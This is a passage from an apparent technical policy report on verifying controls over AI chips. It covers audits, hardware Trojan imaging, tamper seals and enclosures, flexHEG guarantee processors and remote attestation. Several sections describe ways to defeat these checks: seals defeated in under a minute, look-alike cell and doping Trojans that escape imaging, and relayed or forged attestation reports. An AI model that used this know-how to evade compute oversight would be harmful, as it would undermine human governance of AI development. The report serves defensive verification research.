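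If half of all auditors would deliberately ignore signs of cheating under such conditions, the overall chance of detection would be at most 50%, even with a perfect check, and sending the same auditor again wouldn't raise it. BIS or Nvidia could reduce this risk by choosing an outside firm, paying it from a common fund and receiving its report directly. Rotating the firms would also help, because the buyer would have less time to befriend the auditors. If such an audit cost $1 million, it would add 0.04% to the cost of $2.5 billion of purchases.

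An auditor who only counts boxes will count replicas as real servers, even if the auditor is independent and honest. The BIS officer in December did not work for Super Micro, yet Sun allegedly expected the same replicas to pass.

Outside reviewers can also examine the wrong transactions. In 2024, a Super Micro director, a law firm and forensic accountants reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls, according to *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026). The buyer in the indictment accounted for only about 0.7% of Super Micro's $14.9 billion revenue that fiscal year. If the reviewers had drawn 11 sales at random, with each sale's chance of selection proportional to its value, they would have had about a 7% chance of including one of that buyer's purchases. The real chance was probably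 higher, because they looked only at exports and may have picked the riskier ones. Even so, their finding was weak evidence about any particular customer.

A second board-led review, which ended in August 2026, did cover the transactions in the indictment. It found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. It also found no evidence that Super Micro had sold restricted products to banned companies or individuals. That finding is compatible with the prosecutors' account, in which the buyer on the invoice could legally receive the servers but was buying them for banned customers.

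An independent auditor might have found the false leases more easily than the fake servers. Calling the landlords, using contact details that didn't come from the buyer, would have taken a few hours. With the buyer's permission, an auditor could also ask the local utility to confirm the large power connection that a data centre needs. These checks would miss a buyer that rents real space and leaves it empty. But a company that can't show where it will plug in $2.5 billion of servers should have to explain why, even if its warehouse is full of boxes.

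## Imaging chips to find hidden changes in the circuit

An inspector who switches on a server and checks its device keys can be fairly sure that the right chips are inside, but a genuine chip may still lack a working control. The manufacturer may have left out the control's circuit, or included it as a decoy without properly connecting it to the rest of the chip, a possibility that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises. Somebody may also have changed a few logic gates so that the control never blocks anything. Security researchers call a hidden malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan.

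Who would make a hidden change to the circuit depends on the rule. If a US law requires a control in exported chips, the US designer has little reason to sabotage it, so a buyer would probably have to alter chips one at a time after delivery. Under a treaty, a government might have its chip designers, factories and cloud companies work together against the inspectors. They could change the masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the same circuit onto every chip.

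### Testing a chip from the outside

The cheapest check is to run the chip and give it a job that the control should make it refuse. If the control is missing, the chip will accept the job. Inspectors can test every chip this way without damaging any. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, recommend such tests as a routine step but expect only limited assurance from them, because a Trojan can stay dormant until a rare event triggers it. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, an inspector who tried a billion numbers a second could need almost 600 years to find it.

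Inspectors can also measure a chip's power use and look for the effect of extra circuitry. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), these measurements typically miss Trojans that are more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original design. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so the smallest detectable change would be 8 million to 80 million transistors. The methods may have improved since 2015, but a change to a few gates is far below that limit.

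### Comparing the silicon with the design

A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors, but it images only the surface. To examine a whole circuit, a laboratory has to photograph each layer and then remove it to expose the next, and modern chips have up to 100 layers.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues used a shorter process in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip to reach the lowest layer, which contains the standard cells. These are small ready-made blocks that each do a simple logical operation. The method destroys the chip and leaves most of the wiring above the cells unexamined, so it could miss a change made only in that wiring.

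The microscope took thousands of overlapping pictures, 4,225 for one of the chips, and software stitched them together. The software then aligned the combined image with the design file, which gives the position and type of every cell, and cut out a picture of each cell. It compared each cell with another that should have been the same type. Where the design showed filler, which only takes up space, it looked for the vertical connections that a working cell needs.

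Moos had designed four chips and had them manufactured at feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. He couldn't add Trojans to the finished chips, so he changed the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. Each chip then differed from its altered file in ten places, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. In four places the chip contained a working cell where the file showed filler, and in the other six it contained a different cell from the one in the file.

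| Feature size | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, a sensitivity of 92.5%. All three misses were among the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. With so few cases, the true sensitivity for replaced cells on that chip could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

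The 517 false alarms amount to only one in every 6,600 cells, but every chip had at least six. An inspector who treated any alarm as proof of a hidden change would therefore accuse every honest manufacturer. A person must check each flagged cell, which is manageable for a few hundred. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair can cover a whole row. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips to improve the results.

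### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues tested whether better images would be enough. They reanalyzed the same pictures with a new method that records only the positions of the vertical connections in each cell. The method averages up to 50 examples of each cell type to get a clean pattern, then flags any cell that fits another type's pattern better than its own.

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, because the software misclassified bright spots in the pictures as connections. The results are encouraging, but this isn't an independent replication, because three of the researchers, including Moos, had worked on the first study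 and the team examined no new chips.

The original changes were also random, whereas a real adversary would choose ones that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different jobs. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs had identical patterns of connections. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had some nearly identical pairs. In tests, their method missed most or all swaps within the identical pairs.

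In a simulated design for a small processor, replacing a few cells with look-alikes disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs away from protected functions. The researchers never manufactured the processor and examined only images, so they don't know whether electrical tests would have exposed the change. But an inspector who relies on images of this kind has almost no chance of detecting it.

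Dorschel and colleagues propose that chip designers avoid the look-alike cells. An adversary could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Their 28 nm design had to exclude nine cell types, which increased the chip's area, delay and power use by less than 0.05% each. A treaty could require this for new chips, but it wouldn't help with the millions of AI chips that already exist.

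Other changes don't alter the shape of the circuit. In 2013, Becker and colleagues described Trojans that change only the doping, the tiny amounts of impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang writes in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) that even an electron microscope would not show these Trojans. That seems too pessimistic, because Sugawara and colleagues reported in 2014 that some electron-microscope techniques reveal differences in doping.

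Cost is a bigger obstacle. *Two Countermeasures* reports that a good image of the layer where the wiring meets the transistors costs 16 times as much as an image of a wiring layer, and describes the search for doping changes as extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues also expect uniformly good images of doping across a whole chip to be expensive, and would reserve the technique for chips that need the most assurance.

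### When one chip is enough

If somebody changed the masks, every chip printed from them has the change, so a sample of one is enough to include an altered chip. The chance of detection is then the chance that the examination finds the change on that chip. Imaging more chips helps if the misses are random. If dust or blur hides the change half the time, independently on each chip, imaging four chips gives a 94% chance of finding it. But if the examination misses an altered cell because it looks like the original, imaging more chips won't help, since the cell looks the same on all of them.

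A factory could also keep two sets of masks and use the altered set only for certain customers, so inspectors would have to sample multiple batches. If one batch in 20 came from the altered masks, they would need to image a chip from each of 45 batches for a 90% chance of finding an altered one, assuming they would recognise it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could sample chips at the factory, perhaps midway through production. Unfinished chips would be cheaper to destroy and have less wiring in the way, but inspectors would not see the layers that the factory adds later.

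Changes to individual chips are much more expensive to find. In the earlier example of 100 altered chips among 10,000, inspectors need to sample 230 chips for a 90% chance of drawing an altered one, and electron microscopy destroys all 230. At the Super Micro servers' price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, a single data centre would lose about $4 million of hardware. For the world's stock in mid-2026, Shavit's equation gave 4,740 samples a year to catch a frontier training run. Excluding the cost of microscopes, destroying that many H100s would cost about $84 million a year, more than half of the IAEA's 2022 safeguards budget.

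*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests ways to speed up imaging. One is to strip several copies of a chip to different depths and scan all the layers at the same time. This works for a change in the masks because every copy has the same change. If somebody has altered a single chip, the other copies won't show it.

### Looking through the silicon with infrared light

Huang's method leaves the chip intact. Silicon is nearly transparent to infrared light with a wavelength slightly above 1,000 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera without its infrared filter can detect some of that light. A lamp shines through the back of the chip, and the camera records the reflection from the lowest layers of metal. *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), a post on Huang's bunniestudios blog, demonstrates this with a $180 inspection camera.

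The chip can stay on its circuit board, so inspectors could examine the same chip that goes back into service. The back of the silicon has to be exposed. This is common in modern packaging, but inspectors would first have to remove an AI chip's cooling equipment. Huang has since built an automated machine, and bunniestudios' *A Kinematically Coupled, Nanometer-Resolution Piezo Focus Stage* (2024) describes the part that keeps the chip in focus. Another post on the blog, *Designing The Light Source for IRIS*, includes a picture of an Nvidia graphics chip made with 5 nm technology, taken by another enthusiast, Fritzchens Fritz.

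Infrared light can show large blocks such as memories and input circuits, but not individual gates, which are less than a micrometre tall even at 28 nm. Huang expects it to measure the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns, even on chips below 10 nm. An inspector could therefore notice a different processor that had been falsely labelled, a missing block or a large addition, but not a few replaced cells.

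Huang proposes combining the images with self-tests. A Trojan might include extra circuitry that supplies the correct answers during a test, but if the test is demanding enough, that circuitry has to be large enough to show up in infrared. This is plausible, but the designer has to build a suitable test into the chip. Huang demonstrates the method on photographs and doesn't measure how many Trojans it would find, so nobody can yet put a sensitivity into the sampling formula.

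Some X-ray methods can show the pattern of transistors without destroying the chip, but they need a building-sized light source, and few exist. Inspectors might occasionally send a disputed chip to one. Infrared imaging is more realistic for routine checks and could cover every chip in a sample at little cost. But inspectors would still need just as many destructive examinations to find small changes to individual chips.

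### From test chips to an H100

The 28 nm images covered slightly less than one square millimetre and took 36 hours. An H100's main processor is about 814 square millimetres. At the same speed and level of detail, one microscope running continuously would take about three and a half years to image it. The H100's features are also much smaller. If imaging them required pixels half as wide, there would be four times as many pixels, and the job would take 14 years.

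False alarms grow with the area too. At the rates found on the 28 nm chip, an H100 would produce about 305,000 false alarms with the first team's method, or 77,000 with the later one, which looked only for replaced cells. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 5,100 hours for the first method or 1,300 for the later one. An H100 also packs more cells into each square millimetre than the 28 nm chip, so the real numbers could be higher.

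Faster equipment would help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that some mask-making machines use 260,000 electron beams at once, and a microscope with many beams could divide the work similarly. Inspectors could also image only the part of the chip that contains the control. If that part were one square millimetre and took 36 hours to image, one microscope could image 230 chips in a little under a year. Inspectors would also have to trace the control's connections to the rest of the processor, or they might approve a decoy. They might also need to examine the memory that holds the first program the chip runs at start-up, because malicious software there could hide itself from later checks.

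Nobody knows how sensitive imaging would be on a chip like the H100. Electron microscopes can photograph even the latest transistors, but the published detection rates come from chips at 28 nm and above, while the H100 uses a 5 nm-class process. Dorschel and colleagues found that cells on their 28 nm chip looked more alike on average than those on the older chips, and they predict from this single 28 nm cell library that the trend will continue. More data would settle the question, but *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that stripping and imaging even one chip takes so much time and money that any single organisation struggles to collect enough examples. The paper examines federated learning, in which organisations train a shared detection model without handing over their images.

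The studies imaged single flat chips, but AI chip packages contain several pieces. An H100 has stacks of memory beside its main processor, each with eight thin memory chips on top of a control chip, and a B200 has two main processors. To check a whole H100 package, a laboratory would have to separate and prepare each piece, because an infrared picture from above would probably show little below the top of a memory stack. This matters if a Trojan outside the main processor could defeat a safeguard. For example, a safeguard that monitors what the processor stores in memory, such as Shavit's fingerprints, might be vulnerable to a change in the memory's control chip.

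Inspectors also need something to compare the images with. AI chip designs are closely guarded secrets, but inspectors may not need the full design. The researchers' public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, includes only simplified files with the outlines of the cells, and the software learns what each type of cell looks like from the images. A company might accept a similar disclosure for an AI chip, although competitors could learn something even from a map of the cells. To find individually altered chips, inspectors could compare one chip with another of the same model and might not need the design at all.

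If the designer is also under suspicion, a match between the chip and the file isn't enough, because the Trojan may be in the file. Inspectors would then need the original code describing the circuit, and would have to establish that it contains no Trojan and that the layout implements it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing the layout with the code as an open research problem. Inspectors could rerun the design software, but it may not produce the same layout twice, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Companies would presumably resist handing over the code, though the paper notes that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, so disclosure might harm the companies less than it first appears.

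## Seals and tamper-responding enclosures

At the speeds researchers have reached so far, imaging one H100 would take years, so inspectors couldn't do it at every visit. Seals and protective enclosures can reduce what inspectors need to examine by providing evidence that nobody has opened a chip's housing since it left the factory, but they can't reveal a hidden change made at the factory.

### Resistance, evidence and response

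*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* separates features that make tampering harder from features that detect it, respond to it or leave evidence of it.

A tamper-resistant housing, such as a block of hard resin around the chip, slows an attacker down. It requires nothing from an inspector, but an attacker with enough time may get through without leaving any sign. A tamper-evident housing may be easy to open, but opening it should leave a trace. An inspector has to visit, know what an untouched housing looks like and examine it closely enough to see the difference. A tamper-responding housing uses sensors to detect attempts to get in, and responds by erasing the chip's keys or disabling the chip. The inspector then mainly has to check whether the chip still has its keys, which may be possible from a distance.

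Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that evidence of tampering is enough to verify what owners have already done with their chips. A promise about future use also requires a response to tampering, because a government that decides to leave an agreement can send the inspectors home and break every seal without caring that the damage shows.

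### How quickly people defeat seals

A seal is the simplest tamper-evident device. It records entry but isn't meant to prevent it. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, summarises 15 years of work by a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The team studied 244 seals in detail, from plain mechanical ones to electronic ones, with prices that differed by a factor of 10,000. It counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker could remove it and then put back the original or a counterfeit without the usual inspection detecting the tampering.

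The team defeated all 244. The table covers the fastest attack on each seal, with one well-practised person working alone and using simple tools.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Extra cost for another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

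Attackers often took much longer to become good at an attack than to devise it. On average, each extra dollar in a seal's price added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it. In an earlier study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported defeating all 94 seals they examined. The team at Argonne, another US national laboratory, later assessed well over 1,000 devices, systems and programmes, including nuclear safeguards equipment, according to the laboratory's *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2012).

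The evidence behind the perfect score at Los Alamos is uneven. The team developed 393 attacks and proved about 28 of them (7%) in blind tests with people who use or inspect the seals. Another 7% passed more informal tests. For just over half, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team had no users to test against and relied on its own judgement. Someone convinced by a briefing might still have spotted the attack in practice. But the attacks took so little time and money that most of them would probably pass stricter tests.

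These figures also weaken Petrie and Aarne's argument about scale. They accept that attackers can apparently break some older seals, but think it would be difficult to break the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. By Shavit's equation, a run of 10^25 operations needs 314 H100s for a year. If each chip had its own seal, one practised person could defeat all 314 in a little over seven hours, with less than $300 in tools and supplies. Altering the chips would take far longer, and cameras under the inspectors' control might record the work. The argument therefore depends much more on the cameras, and on how hard the chips are to alter, than on the seals.

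### What training and better seals can add

Johnston reports that 60% of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, usually a better way of installing or inspecting the seal. Another 27% have feasible countermeasures that are more difficult or expensive. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks on the particular seal they use, and to practise on seals that somebody has attacked.

Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices* reports that people can discover tampering if they test for it specifically, but most seals get only a quick look. The article also cites Michaud, who worked with the Argonne team on training IAEA inspectors and believes attackers could defeat seals on nuclear containers too.

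A seal is also more useful if it has a feature that is hard to copy. The IAEA's Cobra seal, for example, closes a loop of optical fibres and cuts some of them at random. Light through the remaining fibres forms a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a new photograph taken at the next visit, so a replacement seal should be obvious. A serial number on an ordinary sticker gives much weaker protection, since the brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move such stickers.

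A unique pattern doesn't necessarily protect against somebody who opens the original seal, closes it again and repairs any damage. Most of the attacks that Los Alamos National Laboratory described in a news release worked this way. Designers can look for such weaknesses early by working with professional attackers, as the designers of an adhesive label called VOID-3 did when improving it for the IAEA (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010). This costs more and takes longer, but it can expose flaws before the design is final.

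Johnston doesn't measure how often a trained inspector would notice an attack on a seal, so any figure for that rate is a guess. If inspectors noticed half of attacks, then in the earlier example of 10,000 chips with 100 altered, they would need to check about 460 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip, compared with 230 if they noticed every attack. At five minutes per seal, 460 checks would take one inspector about a week. If inspectors noticed only one attack in ten, they would need to check about 2,300 chips.

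Inspectors could add a second seal of a different kind. If each seal independently reveals tampering half the time, at least one will reveal it 75% of the time, and the sample falls to about 306. But an attacker who has learned to defeat both seals may do so on every chip, since Johnston's team counted an attack as successful only if it reliably fooled the inspection.

### From a seal to a sensor

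A conventional seal must preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives. Johnston considers this a basic flaw because it gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or fit a counterfeit seal. His team's alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, stores information when it is installed and erases it at the first sign of tampering. To hide the tampering, the attacker would have to restore information that no longer exists. The team built nearly two dozen prototypes.

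Tamper-responding enclosures work on the same principle, with the chip's device key as the information. The process has three steps.

1. **Sensing.** A thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls of the enclosure, or forms a mesh inside them. Anyone who drills or cuts through a wall is likely to break or disturb it.
2. **Measurement.** A circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance and compares it with the normal value. Other sensors can measure temperature, radiation, laser light and sudden changes in voltage, because some attacks disturb the electronics without breaking the wall. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.
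3. **Erasure.** If a reading leaves its permitted range, the circuit erases the device key and any other secrets. This has to happen before the attacker can reach the circuit and stop it.

A chip that has lost its key may still be able to compute, but it can no longer prove its identity. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors know to investigate any chip that stops sending it. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the enclosure also has to disable the chip permanently. It could do this by applying an excessive voltage to critical parts, a method manufacturers could add to existing designs. Another option is to scatter thousands of one-time electronic switches across the chip and flip them when the sensors detect tampering, but designers would have to build in the switches from the start.

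A radio sensor could replace some of the wiring. In a 2022 experiment by Staat and colleagues, two antennas inside a full-sized server monitored how radio waves travelled between them. The system could detect a needle less than a millimetre thick, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025). Owners could add such a system to servers they already have. The 2025 paper studies programmable reflecting surfaces as a way to address three remaining problems, so the method is still at the research stage. Petrie and Aarne note that the radio prototype they reviewed had been tested only against metal probes.

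### Keys that depend on the walls

Batteries are inconvenient in a device that should stay closed for years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends exploring physical unclonable functions as a way to avoid them. A physical unclonable function derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose. In an enclosure, these could be variations in the electrical properties of the mesh.

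Each time the chip starts, a circuit measures the mesh and calculates the key from the result, so the chip doesn't have to store the key while it is off. If somebody drills through the wall while the chip is off, the next measurement will differ and produce the wrong key. The chip then can't sign reports or decrypt its data, even though no sensor was running during the attack.

Calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the enclosure would still need active sensors while the power is on. An attacker might also read the key from the ordinary circuits it passes through when the chip uses it.

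A wrong key also might not stop the chip from working. It would if the chip needed the key to decrypt its firmware, but Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock every device. A disloyal employee at the manufacturer could leak the firmware.

### What a certificate proves

The US standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys, FIPS 140, has four levels. Level 1 has few physical requirements. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as a seal or coating. Level 3 requires a stronger housing that erases the keys if somebody opens a cover. Level 4 requires the device to detect and respond to penetration from any direction, and to withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages.

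Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on the market in 2025 with a level 4 certificate, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public attack that had broken any of the four, although somebody had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

A certificate shows that a device passed a prescribed set of tests, but inspectors would need to know the chance that a well-funded government could open the enclosure without triggering its tamper response. Petrie and Aarne think that such attackers could probably compromise the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate how much each additional device would cost them. If every device took months of expert work, an attacker could open a few but not the hundreds or thousands that a large training run needs.

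### A second processor inside the enclosure

The most detailed plan for protecting AI chips in this way is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British government research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would share an enclosure with its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" placed between the chip and the outside world. Several chips could also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor.

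The guarantee processor could certify, for example, that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking the chip if the owner hasn't installed an update for three months. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the keys and, optionally, disable the chip. Keeping this circuit separate should prevent anyone from triggering it remotely.

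A separate processor would make the inspectors' job easier. It could be small and simple, with a published design that reveals none of the AI chip's secrets. Inspectors could then compare random samples of the processor with that design, using the imaging methods that are too slow for a whole H100. They would still have to confirm that no data could bypass the processor.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading chip designs to include the system would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting would be faster. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could probably design and test one retrofittable version in under two years. Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the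 data centre, but an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the chip than a built-in one.

Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. It would start with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they expect to take 2 to 10 person-years. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their AI models from theft.

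Funding has been modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $461,000 for TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post for TamperSec, jonathan h claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but the post is for an engineer to design and prototype hardware. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes a $4.8 million project, led by Northrop Grumman, to prototype a secure graphics processor for military use in the field.

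Petrie and Aarne mention a working flexHEG prototype that measures power use, which tests the monitoring but not yet the enclosure. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among "proposed solutions". The development programme calls for outside experts to attack the finished design, but nobody appears to have published such a test on an enclosure for a modern AI chip.

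### Cooling, repairs and false triggers

AI chips give off more heat than existing secure devices have to remove. A single B200 can produce 1,200 watts, all of which has to leave the enclosure. Designers could put the protective wall between the chip and its cooler, but the wall would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If they put the cooler inside the wall, air or liquid has to carry the heat out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam. The foam would block a straight path for a tool, and a radio sensor could monitor the foam's shape. A liquid-cooled enclosure could have its own closed loop that transfers heat to a second loop at the wall.

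Repairs create a conflict between security and cost. Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after the manufacturer had closed it. Suppose each chip has a 2% chance of needing a repair in a given year, which is only a guess. An enclosure with eight chips then has a 15% chance of needing to be opened that year, and one with a full rack of 72 has a 77% chance. To avoid opening the rack, the manufacturer could include spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. That is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in Google's networks of AI chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

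Large enclosures are still attractive because they need less adaptation to each type of chip. But an attacker who gets through one wall can reach every chip behind it. If technicians have to open an enclosure, inspectors need a procedure that stops the technicians from disguising tampering as maintenance. Inspectors could watch the repair or have a trusted workshop do it, and then record the new seal or key.

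Petrie and Aarne want false triggers to be rare but don't give a rate. If 1% of enclosures triggered by accident each year, an owner with 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 a year, worth about $18 million at the price per H100-equivalent in the Super Micro case. At 0.1%, the owner would lose 100 chips, worth $1.8 million. Erasing the keys without disabling the chip would be cheaper, because a trusted workshop could examine the chip and install new keys.

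Some responses would also endanger staff. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports eight bench tests of physically destroying graphics processors. Four clearly destroyed the chip, and at least two left it intact or had no effect. The researchers had not yet connected the mechanism to a tamper sensor. A real product would need permits and a container that protects people nearby.

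### Why a disabled chip needs fewer visits

If a seal is the only protection, an owner can use an altered chip until an inspector finds it. A tamper-responding enclosure disables the chip as soon as an attack fails, even if no inspector comes, which also makes repeated attempts expensive. The table shows what an owner would lose to obtain 314 working altered chips, enough for the 10^25 run, if each chip had its own enclosure and every failed attack destroyed the chip.

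| Chance that one attack succeeds | Chips attacked | Chips lost | Value of lost chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,400 | 31,086 | $560 million |
| 10% | 3,140 | 2,826 | $51 million |
| 50% | 628 | 314 | $5.7 million |
| 90% | 349 | 35 | $630,000 |

If 10% of attacks succeeded, the owner of 100,000 chips would have 2,826 dead chips to explain. Even with 1,000 false triggers a year, the increase in chips that had stopped reporting would be obvious, and inspectors could check those chips instead of sampling the whole site. If 90% of attacks succeeded, the 35 dead chips would not stand out from the false triggers. Inspectors would then have to sample the whole site, and the attackers might have repaired the enclosures well enough to pass some of the checks.

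The success rate would probably rise with practice. An attacker might destroy several hundred chips while learning and then succeed nearly every time. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring owners to hand over every dead chip for examination, including those that supposedly failed by accident, and by investigating any that went missing.

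## Signed reports from the chip itself (remote attestation)

If an enclosure erases a chip's device key, the chip can no longer sign messages. The missing messages warn inspectors only if they regularly expect them from that chip. Remote attestation provides these messages, which are signed reports of the chip's identity and software that someone can check remotely. On an Nvidia chip, this takes five steps.

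1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret device key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite later. It also issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, each piece of firmware verifies Nvidia's signature on the next piece before letting it run. The chip also computes hashes of the firmware, known as measurements, and combines them with its fused secret to derive a second key for signing reports.
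3. The inspector sends a random number that nobody has used before. Without it, the owner could save one good report and send copies forever.
4. The chip returns the number in a signed report, together with 64 records that contain the hashes of its firmware and settings.
5. The inspector's software follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of approved values.

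Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out most of this sequence for the H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. Nvidia publishes only an outline, and one of its talks and its patents differ on which of the chip's internal processors produces the report. Gu and colleagues think the discrepancy doesn't affect security, since both processors are in the protected part of the chip. It would matter to inspectors who wanted to image only the circuit that guards the key, because they would first have to find that circuit.

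### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that something holding the chip's signing key answered after the inspector sent the number. If the key has never left the chip, the report also proves that the firmware measured at start-up was on the approved list.

A signed report doesn't prove where the chip is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to the connection that carries it. None prevented an attacker from showing a customer a genuine server's report while diverting the customer's data to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A replica server could fool a distant inspector in a similar way by relaying the random number to a real chip elsewhere. The inspector can't block the relay by disconnecting the server from the network, because the server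 has to be online to report. Measuring the signal's delay may help reveal the relay.

The report also doesn't show what the chip has computed, because its measurements cover only the chip's firmware and settings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that chips also sign certificates that identify the code and data used to produce a particular model. Developers have already built a limited version, but an owner could delete an incriminating certificate unless the firmware ensured that every large job left one. The report can also miss a hardware Trojan, because changing a few logic gates doesn't change the firmware's hashes.

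The measurements also describe the chip as it was at its last start, and the owner can restart it. The H100's protected mode is optional, and a mode change takes effect at the next reset. Suppose an owner runs a chip in a forbidden mode for half of each day, and restarting it takes longer than the inspector allows for answering a challenge. One challenge a day at a random time would have a 99% chance of catching the owner within a week. If the owner used the forbidden mode for only a tenth of each day, the chance would be 52% after a week and 96% after a month.

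### Checking every chip every day

In the earlier example, inspectors had to examine 230 of 10,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered ones. With attestation, all 10,000 can report every day at almost no cost. If the 100 altered chips run unapproved firmware and the owner can't forge reports, all 100 will fail the check on the first day.

If the owner can forge reports for the altered chips, none of them fails on any day. Write k for the chance that the owner has a working method of forgery. The detection probability is then simply

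P = 1 − k

The number of reports doesn't appear in this formula. If inspectors put k at 30%, clean reports from every chip lower their suspicion of the owner from 20% to 7%, and another year of clean reports doesn't lower it further. So the inspectors' main problem is estimating k.

Frequent checks also produce regular false alarms, even when the error rate is low. If 10,000 chips report every hour, inspectors receive 240,000 reports a day, and a false-alarm rate of one in a million produces a false alarm about every four days. Many of these should be easy to resolve. For example, an owner might have installed new firmware before Nvidia added it to the approved list.

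### What Nvidia and the server makers offer

Nvidia introduced attestation for AI chips with the H100 generation, as part of a product called confidential computing. Confidential computing protects a cloud customer's data from the cloud company's staff and software. To do this, the AI chip needs a server processor with a feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which runs the customer's program in a protected area of the server. In the standard arrangement, software in that area also checks the AI chip's report.

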